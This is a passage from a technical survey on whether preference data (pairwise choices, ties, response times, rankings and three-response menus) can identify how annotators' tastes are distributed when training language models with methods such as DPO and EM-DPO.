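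In our example, the formula gives 2.4 for C and 0.4 for D. Both values are too low, but they clearly distinguish the two populations. Without the correction, DPO's approximation predicts that 59.9% prefer the longer answer. The correction lowers this prediction to 58.9% in D, closer to the true 57.6%. In C, it lowers the prediction too far, to 54.2%, because two terms of a Taylor series are a poor approximation when tastes are this strongly opposed.

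Shirali and colleagues tested this correction only in a small artificial environment, with 40 prompts, 40 responses arranged in a circle and three equally common types of user. Responses that suited either of two outlying types had the highest average reward. Plain DPO favoured responses in between, while the corrected version favoured those with the highest average reward. A correction stronger than the theory prescribes favoured them more.

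They also studied a much richer design, in which every type of user labels every pair. When all types agree, the odds that they chose the second response are the product of their separate odds, exp(ΣΔr). The logarithm of these odds is the average reward difference times the number of types, so a modified DPO loss that uses only unanimous pairs recovers the best policy. They prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss that works directly on the policy has to discard the pairs on which types disagree. These pairs can be most of the data. For example, with three types whose reward differences are 2, 0 and −2, only 10.5% of pairs are unanimous.

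They tested this loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on chatbot responses, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. For each pair, they redrew the three simulated verdicts until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people. Their practical alternative is to fit a reward model for each type, average the rewards and relabel the data.

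### Noise, lasting disagreement and hidden ties

A forced choice can also hide the fact that an annotator has no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses this one pair at a time, without assuming a logit or any features. For a given pair, let m be the probability that a person prefers the first response minus the probability that they prefer the second. Across people, m has mean μ and variance τ, and τ measures lasting disagreement. The share of responses that are really ties, refusals or abstentions is α. When the interface forces a choice, the paper assumes that a fair coin toss decides these responses.

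Anonymous forced choices reveal μ and nothing else. Saravanan and colleagues derive exactly which values of α and τ are compatible with it:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For the comparison in C and D, μ is 0.152. The data are therefore consistent with any α up to 0.848 and, if α is zero, with any τ up to 0.977. The true value of τ is 0.557 in C and 0.093 in D.

Asking each person to judge the same pair twice identifies τ. If verdicts are coded as +1 or −1, and a person's two verdicts are independent given the kind of person they are, the expected product of the two verdicts is m² for each person and μ² + τ across the population. The covariance of the two verdicts is therefore τ. Equivalently, τ is twice the difference between how often two strangers disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves. In C this is 2 × (48.8% − 21.0%), which gives 0.557 when calculated from the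 unrounded rates.

Repeated comparisons can't identify α, because a person who tosses a coin instead of declaring a tie looks the same as one who has a noisy 50/50 preference. Letting people abstain identifies α directly, along with μ, but adds no information about τ in this model. A developer who wants all three needs both repeated comparisons and data with an option to abstain.

Saravanan and colleagues connect these quantities to three decisions: average out the noise, personalise, or ask the user for more information. In simulations where μ took the same values in all three situations, a rule based on anonymous choices did about as well as guessing, and only repeats combined with abstentions identified all three situations reliably. They generated all their data from the constructions in their proofs, so the tests check the formulas but not how real annotators behave. They also caution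 that lasting disagreement may arise because annotators read the instructions differently, rather than because they hold different values.

### What ties reveal about strength

With a model of when people declare ties, even single anonymous answers can identify F. The Davidson model, a standard extension of Bradley–Terry, adds a parameter ν > 0 for the willingness to declare a tie. For a person with utility difference u = z′β, the probabilities are

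P(first) = e^(u/2) / (e^(u/2) + e^(−u/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^(u/2) + e^(−u/2) + ν)

The tie probability is the same at u and −u, so it is an even function of z′β. People with strong tastes in either direction rarely declare ties, and opposite tastes no longer cancel. The difference between the shares for the first and second responses is an odd function and is the same in C and D.

With ν = 1 and bz = 2, everyone in C declares a tie with probability 24.5%. In D the indifferent majority does so with probability 33.3%, which brings the overall share of ties to 31.6%. With about 170 anonymous answers, the difference in tie shares between C and D would be two standard errors. A developer who did not let annotators declare ties would not observe this difference.

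We can find ν from pairs with z = 0, for which everyone's tie probability is ν/(2 + ν). The second derivatives of the tie share at z = 0 are −νE[βₖβₗ]/(2(2 + ν)²), which gives the second moments. Higher even derivatives give the higher even moments unless ν takes one of a countable set of exceptional values. For example, the fourth derivative vanishes at ν = 10, where people would declare ties in five out of six comparisons between equally good responses. The odd moments come from the difference between the shares choosing each response, with a similar exception. If ν is not an exceptional value and F satisfies the Carleman condition, one answer per annotator identifies F.

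This relies on ν being the same for everyone, which is doubtful. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgements, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across annotators. An annotator who never declares a tie has ν = 0, and their answers provide no more information than forced choices. If willingness to declare ties varies, a low tie rate may reflect either strong tastes or reluctance to declare ties, and we need linked answers to tell which.

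### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times may show how strong a preference is without annotator identifiers or extra questions. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, gives the drift-diffusion model from psychology as the usual explanation. In this model, evidence about two options accumulates as a random walk in continuous time, with an average speed, or drift, equal to the utility difference u. The person chooses when the total reaches one of two boundaries, a or −a. The probability of choosing the first option is σ(2au), so the choices alone follow the logit model.

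*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* applies the model to anonymous annotators who each answer once. Their utilities differ, but they share the boundary a, which the analyst doesn't know. Earlier work, such as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), used response times to estimate a single reward function.

The joint density of choosing the first option at time t is

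½ f₀(t) exp(au − u²t/2)

where f₀ is the density of response times for an indifferent person. For the second option, au changes sign. A person's average response time is a·tanh(au)/u, which is an even function of u. At 2au = 2, people in C take on average 24% less time than they would over two equally good responses. In D the saving is only 5%, because four out of five people are indifferent.

The paper's estimators recover the average preference. They multiply each verdict, coded as +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on the response time and the boundary and is close to zero for very slow answers. With this weight, the expected product equals u for every person, whatever the distribution of tastes. The estimators infer the boundary from the fastest answers, since even people with strong preferences need some time to reach it. Regressing the weighted verdicts on z then gives the average coefficients.

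The same density determines the whole distribution. Dividing the observed density of choices of the first response at time t by ½f₀(t) leaves E[exp(au − u²t/2)]. As a function of t, this is a Laplace transform, and it determines the distribution of |u| with each person weighted by exp(au). Choices of the second response determine the distribution with weights exp(−au) instead. For each w > 0, this gives two equations for the number of people with u = w and the number with u = −w, and they have a unique solution. Response times for one pair of responses therefore determine the distribution of u for that pair, and pairs in every direction of z determine F. However, inverting a Laplace transform magnifies small errors, so estimating F this way would take far more data than estimating the average.

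In the paper's simulations, the error of the response-time estimator kept falling as the sample grew, while the error of a choice-only Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off. The paper also tested both methods on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. It compared only the direction of the two-feature coefficient vector with a benchmark, the average of 98 separate Bradley–Terry fits. With 5,000 anonymous decisions, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the benchmark (an angle of about 4 degrees), while the choice-only estimate levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994 (about 6.5 degrees). Pooling therefore did little harm here, and response times could remove only part of that harm.

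Standard preference data sets for language models don't record response times, but Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that these can often be recovered from ordinary time stamps. Reading time is a bigger obstacle because long answers take longer to read. The recorded time therefore rises with length even among people who don't care about length, and the model would count the extra time as evidence of a weak preference. The 2026 paper suggests adjustments for time not spent deciding and for boundaries that differ between people, but its experiments don't involve annotators reading chatbot responses.

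### When linked answers aren't independent

Linked answers avoid the problem of reading time, but they have to be independent given β. Memory is the most obvious threat to this independence, because if an annotator recognises a pair and repeats the earlier verdict, the agreement looks like a firm taste. If 52% of the people in D copied their first answer at bz = 2 and the rest judged afresh, the table of two verdicts for D would match the one for C. Asking about different pairs makes copying harder, and the identification result doesn't need exact repeats.

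A habit of choosing the response on the left has a similar effect. An annotator who always chooses the left one picks the same response twice if the order stays the same, and a different response the second time if the developer swaps the order. Randomising the order separately for each comparison removes the spurious agreement on average.

Fatigue usually has the opposite effect. If tired annotators choose as though all their coefficients were multiplied by some k below 1, the cross derivative becomes kE[βₖβₗ]/16 and we underestimate the second moments. When k is the same for everyone, we can correct for this by comparing the slopes of the choice share at zero for first and second answers, because the second slope is k times the first. This requires that some coefficient has a nonzero average and that the developer assigns pairs to the two positions at random.

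Tastes may also change between answers, because annotators learn what to look for or change their minds. If β denotes a person's coefficients at the first answer and γ those at the second, the cross derivative gives E[βₖγₗ]/16. If tastes fluctuate independently around a stable personal level, E[βₖγₗ] is the second moment of the stable levels, which is probably what a developer needs for personalisation. Learning can also change the average tastes, and it can make E[βₖγₗ] differ from E[βₗγₖ], whereas the two are equal when tastes are stable. A developer can check for both effects in the data.

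Spacing the answers out makes annotators less likely to copy their earlier answers but gives their tastes more time to change. Answers from a single session may also share a passing mood, which produces agreement that looks like a lasting taste. If some annotators answer twice in one session and others a week apart, a lower covariance between answers in the second group shows that something temporary contributed to the covariance in the first, but not whether this was memory, mood or a real change in taste.

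## One choice among three or more responses

When each annotator judges a single pair, opposite tastes cancel out. Chidambaram and colleagues propose showing each annotator three responses and asking which is best. One answer per person is then enough to identify the distribution of tastes, and the developer doesn't need to know who gave which answer.

### The third response as the outside option

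The theorem of Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari requires two inside options and an outside option whose utility is zero apart from noise. No response has a utility of zero, but choices depend only on differences in utility, so we can subtract the third response's features from those of the other two. With z₁ = ψ₁ − ψ₃ and z₂ = ψ₂ − ψ₃, the share that picks the first response is

P(1) = ∫ exp(β′z₁) / [1 + exp(β′z₁) + exp(β′z₂)] dF(β)

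The third response contributes the 1 in the denominator, as the outside option did. Three responses therefore correspond to J = 2, the smallest case the theorem covers. At z₁ = z₂ = 0, the three responses have the same features, whatever those are.

Now suppose the second and third responses have the same length and the first is longer, with bz₁ = 2. A person with coefficient b picks the longer response 78.7% of the time and a person with −b picks it 6.3% of the time, which averages 42.5%. Two indifferent people would pick it 33.3% of the time, so the average share now differs between the two pairs. The opposed pair's average is higher because disliking the longer response can lower its share by at most one third, while liking it can raise the share by up to two thirds.

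Population C (60% with b, 40% with −b) therefore picks the first response with probability 0.498, and population D (20% with b, 80% indifferent) picks it with probability 0.424. With about 185 choices, this difference would equal two standard errors. At bz₁ = 0.5, the difference shrinks to 0.7 percentage points, and about 18,000 choices would be needed.

Suppose a menu offers a short, a medium and a long response, with lengths equally spaced at interval d. A person picks the medium response with probability 1/(1 + exp(βd) + exp(−βd)), which is the same for β and −β. This is also the probability of a tie between the short and long responses in the Davidson model with ν = 1. With bd = 1, the medium response gets 24.5% of choices in C and 31.6% in D. Its share gives the developer the same information as ties do, without depending on how willing each annotator is to declare a tie. This assumes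 that utility is linear in length. If it isn't, people who like medium responses best could be mistaken for people who don't care about length.

### The restated theorem

Chidambaram and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) restate the theorem for language models. The conditions are the same as in the 2009 version: the Carleman condition holds, the features take values in an open set containing zero, β is independent of the features, and there are at least three responses. Their model has linear rewards and independent extreme value noise.

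They read the condition on features as requiring enough variation in qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and coherence. The theorem is stricter, because it requires some menus to contain three responses with almost the same features. Since only differences in features matter, the features can vary around any common point, not just zero.

Chidambaram and colleagues rely on random assignment of prompts to annotators for independence, and note that the responses must also be unrelated to the annotator's type.

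Their abstract says that "even incomplete" rankings of three responses are sufficient. In an incomplete ranking here, the annotator names a favourite and leaves the other two unordered, which is the choice in the formula above.

### Finitely many types

Their algorithm also assumes that the population consists of K types, each with its own reward function. The coefficients are bounded because there are finitely many types, so the Carleman condition holds. With a single feature, the first 2K moments determine the distribution, as the first four did for population B.

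Assuming a finite number of types doesn't make pairwise data enough to identify the distribution of tastes, however, because C and D have two types each and fit pairwise data equally well. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) has this problem in its first stage, which fits K reward functions to binary labels alone. It lets the share of each type vary with the prompt and adds a penalty that pushes the shares towards equality. The penalty therefore favours C, whose shares of 60% and 40% are more equal than D's 20% and 80%, even if the data came from D. A second stage adjusts the weights on the reward functions using a small number of extra labelled comparisons that come with information about the user or context, and this information could help where the binary labels can't.

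One can also treat the types as an approximation. *Linear Regression Estimation of Discrete Choice Models* (Bajari, Fox and Ryan, 2007) points out that a growing number of types can approximate any distribution of tastes. Using a finite number is then a computational choice, and the assumptions about features, noise and independence still apply.

### How EM-DPO works

EM-DPO combines direct preference optimization with expectation–maximization, a standard method for fitting models with unobserved groups. Each type k has a share ηₖ and its own language model πₖ. The implied reward of a response y to a prompt x is a constant times ln[πₖ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], where π₀ is the model before preference training. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

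1. For every annotator and type, compute the probability that the type would have made all of that annotator's choices. Each choice has a logit probability based on the implied rewards of the responses on its menu.
2. Multiply by ηₖ and rescale so that the results for each annotator add up to one. This gives γᵢₖ, the probability that annotator i belongs to type k.
3. Set each ηₖ to the average of γᵢₖ over annotators.
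4. Retrain each πₖ on everyone's choices, with annotator i's choices weighted by γᵢₖ.

For example, suppose we already knew the types and shares in population C. An annotator who picked the longer response in the menu above would belong to the type that likes length with probability 0.6 × 0.787/0.498, or about 95%.

The published pseudocode starts from K identical copies of π₀ with equal shares. Those copies would stay identical, because every type would fit every annotator's choices equally well and every copy would receive the same training. Chidambaram and colleagues say they start from K-means clusters instead. They also warn that the method is sensitive to its starting point and may stop at a saddle point.

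### One model for several types

A developer who can't tell which type a user belongs to may still want a single model. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the one that minimises the largest regret, where a type's regret is the expected reward it loses by getting the common model instead of its own best one:

Rₖ(π) = E[rₖ under πₖ] − E[rₖ under π]

The procedure counts negative regret as zero and adds a penalty for moving away from π₀. Its lightweight version trains the common model on all choices, measures each type's regret, raises the weights of types with high regret and trains again. Another variant needs less computation because it only mixes the K existing models, which turns the problem into a finite zero-sum game with a known solution method.

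This criterion depends on which types exist, not on how common they are. In D, making every answer one unit longer causes no regret. In C, 40% of people lose b each if answers are lengthened and the other 60% lose b each if they aren't, so the min-max solution (leaving the penalty aside) is to lengthen answers half of the time. A developer with only anonymous pairs couldn't tell which of these policies was right.

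The lightweight version's largest regret on the opinion polls described in the previous section was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for an equal mixture of the type-specific models. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. Regret is measured against the models that EM-DPO learned, so if EM-DPO found the wrong types, a model with low regret protects the wrong groups.

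### Do the experiments test identification?

Chidambaram and colleagues compare binary with ternary choices only on the simulated personality data, which include two groups with opposite weights. All the models start from Mistral 7B. The table shows the accuracy for each group and, in brackets, the reward margin, the average gap in implied reward between the chosen and the rejected response. As before, when a method has several models, each group's score comes from the model that suits that group best.

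| Method | First group | Opposite group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, three responses | 58.4% (0.152) | 58.4% (0.423) | 63.4% (0.729) |
| EM-DPO, two responses | 51.5% (0.116) | 55.0% (0.134) | 65.1% (0.585) |
| K-means clusters, three responses | 56.0% (0.246) | 56.2% (0.257) | 59.1% (0.688) |
| K-means clusters, two responses | 54.4% (0.222) | 54.7% (0.223) | 58.4% (0.546) |
| One DPO model | 53.2% (0.031) | 51.2% (0.020) | 66.6% (0.228) |
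| Separate models, true labels | 76.0% (0.977) | 77.3% (1.226) | 71.0% (0.696) |

EM-DPO does better on the two opposed groups with three responses, as the theory predicts, but it still does far worse than the models trained with true labels. The claim that ternary EM-DPO does best on both measures is too strong, because the K-means method has a larger margin for the first group and a single DPO model is more accurate for the third. The table has no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

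These scores measure performance, not identification. A choice among three responses provides more information than a choice between two even when identification isn't in doubt. The K-means method also improves with three responses, although it never uses the likelihood that makes the types identifiable. The paper doesn't report whether the algorithm recovers the personality weights and the shares of 30%, 30% and 40%, which would test identification. Three personalities generated the choices, but Chidambaram and colleagues trained four models because margins on validation data improved little beyond that, so the models couldn't match the personalities one to one.

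The data also fall outside the theorem because the trait scores take only three values, so the features don't cover an open set. Exact choice probabilities in three-way choices would still rule out the particular rival population that pairwise data allow, in which the 60% with opposed weights are indifferent instead. The opposed groups have weights of 3 and −3 on openness. When a phrase that scores +1 on openness is offered with two neutral phrases, the simulated population picks it 41.3% of the time and the rival population picks it 33.3% of the time. Comparing how well these two populations fit the ternary data would have been a direct test.

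### Rankings as sequences of choices

An annotator who ranks all three responses gives more information than one who names a favourite. With independent extreme value noise, the probability of the ranking 1, 2, 3 for a person with coefficients β is

[exp(β′ψ₁) / (exp(β′ψ₁) + exp(β′ψ₂) + exp(β′ψ₃))] × [exp(β′ψ₂) / (exp(β′ψ₂) + exp(β′ψ₃))]

A person who ranks three responses in effect chooses the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. This works because, with extreme value noise, the size of the larger of two utilities is independent of which response has it. If response 1 beat both others, we can therefore infer something about how large the better one's utility is, but not which one is better.

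We average the product over F to get the probability of a ranking in the population. Both factors contain the same β, so a ranking links two choices by one person. The next table gives the position of the longer response when bz₁ = 2 and the other two responses are equally long.

| | Population C | Population D |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response ranked first | 49.8% | 42.4% |
| Ranked second | 15.7% | 30.4% |
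| Ranked last | 34.5% | 27.2% |
| Share of its pairs that it wins after splitting | 57.6% | 57.6% |

In the second row, separating C from D takes about 40 rankings, compared with 185 choices of a favourite. In the last row, the developer breaks each ranking into pairs and doesn't record which pairs came from the same ranking. The longer response then wins a pair with the same probability as in a direct comparison, and opposite tastes cancel again. Saravanan and colleagues prove that spreading anonymous comparisons over many prompts doesn't help either. If two populations give the same binary answers on every query, no finite collection of such answers can distinguish them.

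The best-known example of splitting is InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled these pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated, so they put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch element. This prevented the overfitting, but the loss was still a sum over single pairs, so its average is the same in C and D. To learn about differences in taste, the developer has to use the probability of the whole ranking.

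Keeping the pairs linked but treating them as separate judgements leads to a different mistake, because two pairs that share a response also share its noise. Indifferent people rank a given response above both others a third of the time, but would do so only a quarter of the time if the two comparisons were independent. The covariance formula for repeated answers would therefore give a lasting disagreement of 1/3 among people who have no tastes. In a ranking of four, the comparison of responses 1 and 2 shares no noise with the comparison of 3 and 4, so those two do count as linked answers with independent noise.

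Developers also split a single choice into pairs by matching the chosen response with one or all of the rejected ones. In our example, the longer response wins 66.5% of its pairs in C and 59.6% in D, but it would win 57.6% of direct comparisons in both. Annotators who dislike length often pick the third response, and those choices don't record how the first compares with the second. A reward model trained on these pairs as if they were direct comparisons will overstate the appeal of length, and more so in C.

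### Recent data sets with several responses

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) reports that the common practice is to generate a few responses per prompt and label either one pair or all the pairs. It adds that generating extra responses is cheap compared with human labelling, which favours asking for one choice from a larger set of responses.

But the menu has to contain responses that differ. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported considerable disagreement over similar responses from the same model, even between labelers who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied 21 language models and found that sets of four independently sampled responses rarely covered the range of people's values. On average, only 15% of the sets contained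 a response that leaned towards traditional values, and 30% contained one that prioritized economic and physical security.

The proposed remedy is to have one model write all four responses together, with an instruction to represent diverse values. This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. In a further test with an AI judge instead of annotators, models fine-tuned on independently sampled responses beat the original model on the target value about half the time, while models fine-tuned on the more varied responses did so roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

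Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public data set in which annotators from five countries pick one of four responses. It has 233,319 choices from 3,603 people, with a median of 67 per person, and links each choice to its annotator. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. A researcher can therefore identify F from menus with J = 3, from linked answers, or from both, and can check whether the results agree. PRISM also links answers to annotators but has only 27,172 comparisons. HH, an older data set from the AI company Anthropic, has 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators but doesn't show which annotator made each one.

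OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) goes further by collecting rankings. About 1,000 participants from 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts on contested subjects. The released data contain the full rankings, including ties, with annotator identifiers. In a follow-up study, 982 participants ranked three responses, and the analysis split the rankings into pairs to test whether scores based on participants' written criteria predicted the preferred response. The higher-scoring response was preferred a little over 60% of the time. Pairs are adequate for this purpose because the study measured average agreement, not the distribution of tastes.

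### When the responses share noise

A pairwise comparison involves only one noise difference, but with three responses it matters whether the noise terms are independent. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of adding the message "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat". This shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but in a logit model it does, because the ratio of two options' probabilities never depends on a third option (the independence of irrelevant alternatives). A person who is indifferent between the animals would choose "dog" a third of the time instead of half. Random coefficients relax this property for the population, but it still holds for each person.

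This is a particular danger for the theorem because its proof uses menus where the second and third responses have the same features, and such responses may well be near-duplicates. If they are exact duplicates, the person has only two distinct options, the first response's share is σ(β′z₁), and the information about even moments disappears.

The nested logit covers the cases in between. It gives similar options correlated noise, with a parameter λ that runs from 1 (independent) to 0 (identical), and the correlation is 1 − λ². If the second and third responses are similar and have the same features, the first is chosen with probability

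exp(β′z₁) / (2^λ + exp(β′z₁))

When λ = ½ (a correlation of 0.75) and bz₁ = 2, population D picks the longer response 49.9% of the time, and C with independent noise picks it 49.8%. An analyst who assumed independence would conclude that two people in five dislike long answers when nobody does. Full rankings wouldn't reveal the error on this menu, because the frequencies of second and last place also nearly match.

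Menus on which all three responses have the same features reveal departures from independence. Tastes don't affect choices on these menus, so the first response should get 33.3% of choices under independence, but it gets 41.4% when λ = ½. If λ is the same for everyone, this share determines it, and the moment argument still works with 2^λ in place of J, except at exceptional values where a derivative is zero. The correction reduces precision. At λ = ½, the second derivative of the link is a little over half its value under independence, so the curve contains a weaker signal about the spread of tastes.

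The correlation can be high in practice. In the CoVal follow-up study, two of the three responses were rewrites of the other, so an annotator who disliked something in the original that the features don't capture would probably have disliked it in all three. Noise that affects all the responses equally cancels from the choice. The correlation causes problems when some responses resemble each other more than they resemble the others, as in Community Alignment's opening turns, where one model writes three responses together and the fourth is a default answer from Llama.

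Position effects bias the estimates less if the developer randomises the order. Suppose everyone gets 0.5 extra utility from whichever response is shown first. Averaged over random orders, the second derivative of the link is about 8% smaller than the logit formula implies, so an analyst who ignored position would slightly understate the spread of tastes. If the order is recorded, the analyst can correct for this exactly by estimating the bonus from menus whose responses have equal features, then treating it as a known intercept. Annotators who always pick the response in a particular place are harder to deal with. After randomisation they choose each response a third of the time, as do people who care about none of the features, so the analyst will count them as indifferent when estimating F.

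## A fixed set of responses and features learned by a network

The moment argument differentiates choice shares at zero, so it needs the shares for every menu with features close to zero. A developer knows the shares only for the responses annotators saw. If the pool of responses is fixed, more annotators make each share more precise but add no new menus. Generating new responses adds menus, but only up to a limit. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, treat a response as a string of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) from a finite list and with a maximum length, so only finitely many responses exist. An open set of feature values is therefore always an idealisation.

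### Finitely many menus

Suppose the data cover N pairs of responses with feature differences z₁, …, z_N. With unlimited annotators we learn N numbers, P(zᵢ) = E[σ(β′zᵢ)], each the average of a known function of β. These numbers don't determine F if it can have any shape. By Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets, some population with at most N + 1 types has exactly the same N averages as F. So even if F is normal, the data can't distinguish it from a distribution with finitely many types.

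In the next example, accuracy is the only feature and nobody has a negative coefficient, so opposite tastes can't cancel. Exact shares at every z would then determine F, but the data contain only pairs that differ in accuracy by one or two units.

| | Population G | Population H |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 10% have 0, 90% have 2 | 56% have 1, 44% have 4 |
| Average coefficient | 1.80 | 2.33 |
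| Share preferring the more accurate response at z = 1 | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Share at z = 2 | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Share at z = 0.5 | 70.8% | 73.7% |
| Share at z = 4 | 94.9% | 99.0% |

In G, one person in ten doesn't care about accuracy, while in H everyone cares about it, some of them strongly. Any mixture of the two populations fits the data equally well.

The two shares do prove that people differ. If everyone had the same coefficient, a share of 84.3% at z = 1 would mean a coefficient of 1.68 and a share of 96.6% at z = 2, but the actual share is 93.4%. If no coefficients are negative, a share of 96.6% at z = 2 would have proved that everyone has the same coefficient, because any other population with the same share at z = 1 has a lower share at z = 2.

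### Bounds by linear programming

When the data don't determine a quantity, we can still work out the range of values that fit. List d possible coefficients v₁, …, v_d and let xⱼ be the unknown share of people with coefficient vⱼ. The shares must satisfy

xⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ xⱼ = 1 and Σⱼ xⱼ σ(vⱼ′zᵢ) = P(zᵢ) for every pair i

Many quantities of interest, such as the average coefficient or the share of people who don't care about accuracy, have the form Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ with known aⱼ. These quantities and the constraints are linear in x, so linear programming finds the smallest and largest possible values of each quantity.

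With the list 0, 1, 2, 4, the example has three equations for four shares, and populations G and H are the two extreme solutions. The average coefficient therefore lies between 1.80 and 2.33, and between 0 and 10% of people don't care about accuracy. These bounds depend on the list. Adding 8 leaves the lower bound on the average unchanged but raises the upper bound to 3.63. If we replace 8 with ever larger numbers, the upper bound grows without limit, because about 36% of the population can have the largest coefficient on the list. Those people almost always choose the more accurate response at z = 1, whether their coefficient is 8 or 800.

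*Inference for Large-Scale Linear Systems with Known Coefficients* (Fang, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) does this calculation for a simulated market. A consumer buys a good at price w with probability σ(c₀ + c₁w). The intercept c₀ lies between 0.5 and 1 and the price coefficient c₁ between −3 and 0. Each takes √d values, and all d combinations are equally common. The price takes either 4 or 16 evenly spaced values from 0 to 2. The quantity of interest is the distribution of price elasticities, where a consumer's elasticity is the percentage change in their probability of buying when the price rises by 1%. At a price of 1, this elasticity equals c₁(1 − σ(c₀ + c₁)).

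For each threshold, the linear programme bounds the share of consumers whose elasticity lies below it. The bounds were narrower with 16 prices than with 4, and widened as the number of types grew. With 16 types and 16 prices the solution is unique in principle, but the computed bounds didn't quite meet because the equations were nearly redundant, which made the results sensitive to numerical precision.

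The shares come from a sample, so Fang and colleagues also developed a test of whether a proposed value lies within the bounds. At a nominal level of 5%, it wrongly rejected the true lower bound in at most 7.3% of simulated samples, even with about 100,000 types. A conventional bootstrap test wrongly rejected it in more than 15% of samples in a design with 16 types and 2,000 consumers.

Fang and colleagues cite the 2012 article by Fox and coauthors for identification when the price is continuous. However, a continuous price isn't enough to identify an unrestricted F in this model, because the random intercept is a coefficient on a feature that always equals 1, so the two features can't fill an open set. Suppose everyone in one population has c₀ = 0 and c₁ = −1, so that the share who buy is σ(−w). In a second population, everyone has c₁ = −2 and c₀ = 2s, where s varies across people with density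 1/(π cosh s). The two populations have the same share of buyers at every price, but elasticities differ across people only in the second. This doesn't affect the simulation, because its intercepts lie between 0.5 and 1, while the second population's intercepts are unbounded.

### Near zero and away from it

For feature differences to cover an open set around zero, there must be menus of almost identical responses in which each feature can vary on its own. Suppose a developer records the length of the main answer, the length of the caveats and the total length. Because the total is the sum of the other two, every vector of feature differences satisfies z₁ + z₂ − z₃ = 0. We could add 5 to a person's first two coefficients and subtract 5 from the third without changing any choice. The data therefore identify only the distribution of β₁ + β₃ and β₂ + β₃. Dropping the total length, which is redundant,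 solves the problem.

The menus don't have to be near zero if the coefficients are bounded. Suppose that in every pair one response is between one and two units longer than the other, and that no coefficient exceeds M in absolute value. The singularities of σ(βz) then lie on the imaginary axis at odd multiples of πi/β, at least π/M from zero. They are all further from 1.5 than zero is, so the Taylor series of P around z = 1.5 converges near zero. The shares between z = 1 and z = 2 determine this series, and the derivatives of P at zero give the moments as before.

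With several features or more responses, one series may not converge all the way to zero. Iaria and Wang show that for bounded coefficients each series converges at least up to some fixed distance, so we can extend P step by step from any open set to all feature values. They mainly want to predict demand at prices outside the observed range, such as after a merger. They also caution that analytic models exclude kinks and jumps. For example, if some annotators reject every answer above 300 words, we can't learn this from choices between shorter answers.

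If the coefficients are unbounded, the points πi/β approach zero as β grows, so the series around 1.5 is guaranteed to converge only up to zero. As in the log-normal case, we can still find P at every z > 0 and take the limits of its derivatives as z approaches zero. With several features, we do this along the straight line from each observed menu towards zero. If the moments are finite, these limits give them, and the Carleman condition is then enough to determine F.

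All these extensions magnify errors. Between z = 1 and z = 2, the shares in populations G and H never differ by more than about one percentage point, and distinguishing them at two standard errors takes about 4,000 comparisons at the most informative difference. At z = 4 the gap between the shares is four times as large.

### Features that can't move separately

A redundant feature is easy to drop, but a feature that is a curved function of another, such as squared length, is not redundant. As the section on the theorem showed, the second derivative at zero is then one equation in two unknowns. With three responses, of which only one varies in length, it equals

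(2/27) (E[β₁²] + 6E[β₂])

Suppose everyone in one population has β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0. In a second population, half have β₁ = 4, half have β₁ = −2, and everyone has β₂ = −1.5. The average β₁ is 1 in both, and E[β₁²] + 6E[β₂] is 1 in the first and 10 − 9 = 1 in the second. The first two derivatives are therefore the same, although people agree about length in the first population and are sharply divided in the second. Higher derivatives do not resolve this ambiguity, because they add new moments faster than new equations. The first four derivatives involve eight different moments.

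Varying the lengths of two responses at once separates E[β₁²] from E[β₂]. It also helps at the third order, where the derivatives give four equations that determine both E[β₁³] and E[β₁β₂]. Equations also outnumber unknowns at higher orders, but one would have to check that enough of them are independent.

Iaria and Wang point out that McFadden and Train's approximation theorem relies on interactions between features, which the assumptions of the 2012 identification theorem exclude.

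The internal representation of a language model is an extreme case. Suppose we could edit a response in ten independent and continuous ways, for example by changing its length, formality or amount of detail. In the 768-dimensional feature space of the smallest GPT-2, the edited responses would form a surface of at most ten dimensions, which cannot contain an open set of that space. There is also no known edit that changes only one chosen feature, such as the 412th.

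### Learned features and the choice of basis

The theorem treats ψ as known. A developer who uses a frozen language model does know ψ, but many recent reward models learn the features from the same comparisons that reveal people's tastes. Choices then leave the features themselves partly undetermined. For any invertible matrix A,

β′ψ = ((A⁻¹)′β)′ (Aψ)

so we can replace ψ by Aψ and β by (A⁻¹)′β without changing anyone's utility for any response. F is therefore defined only relative to a basis, that is, a particular choice of features among all their invertible linear combinations.

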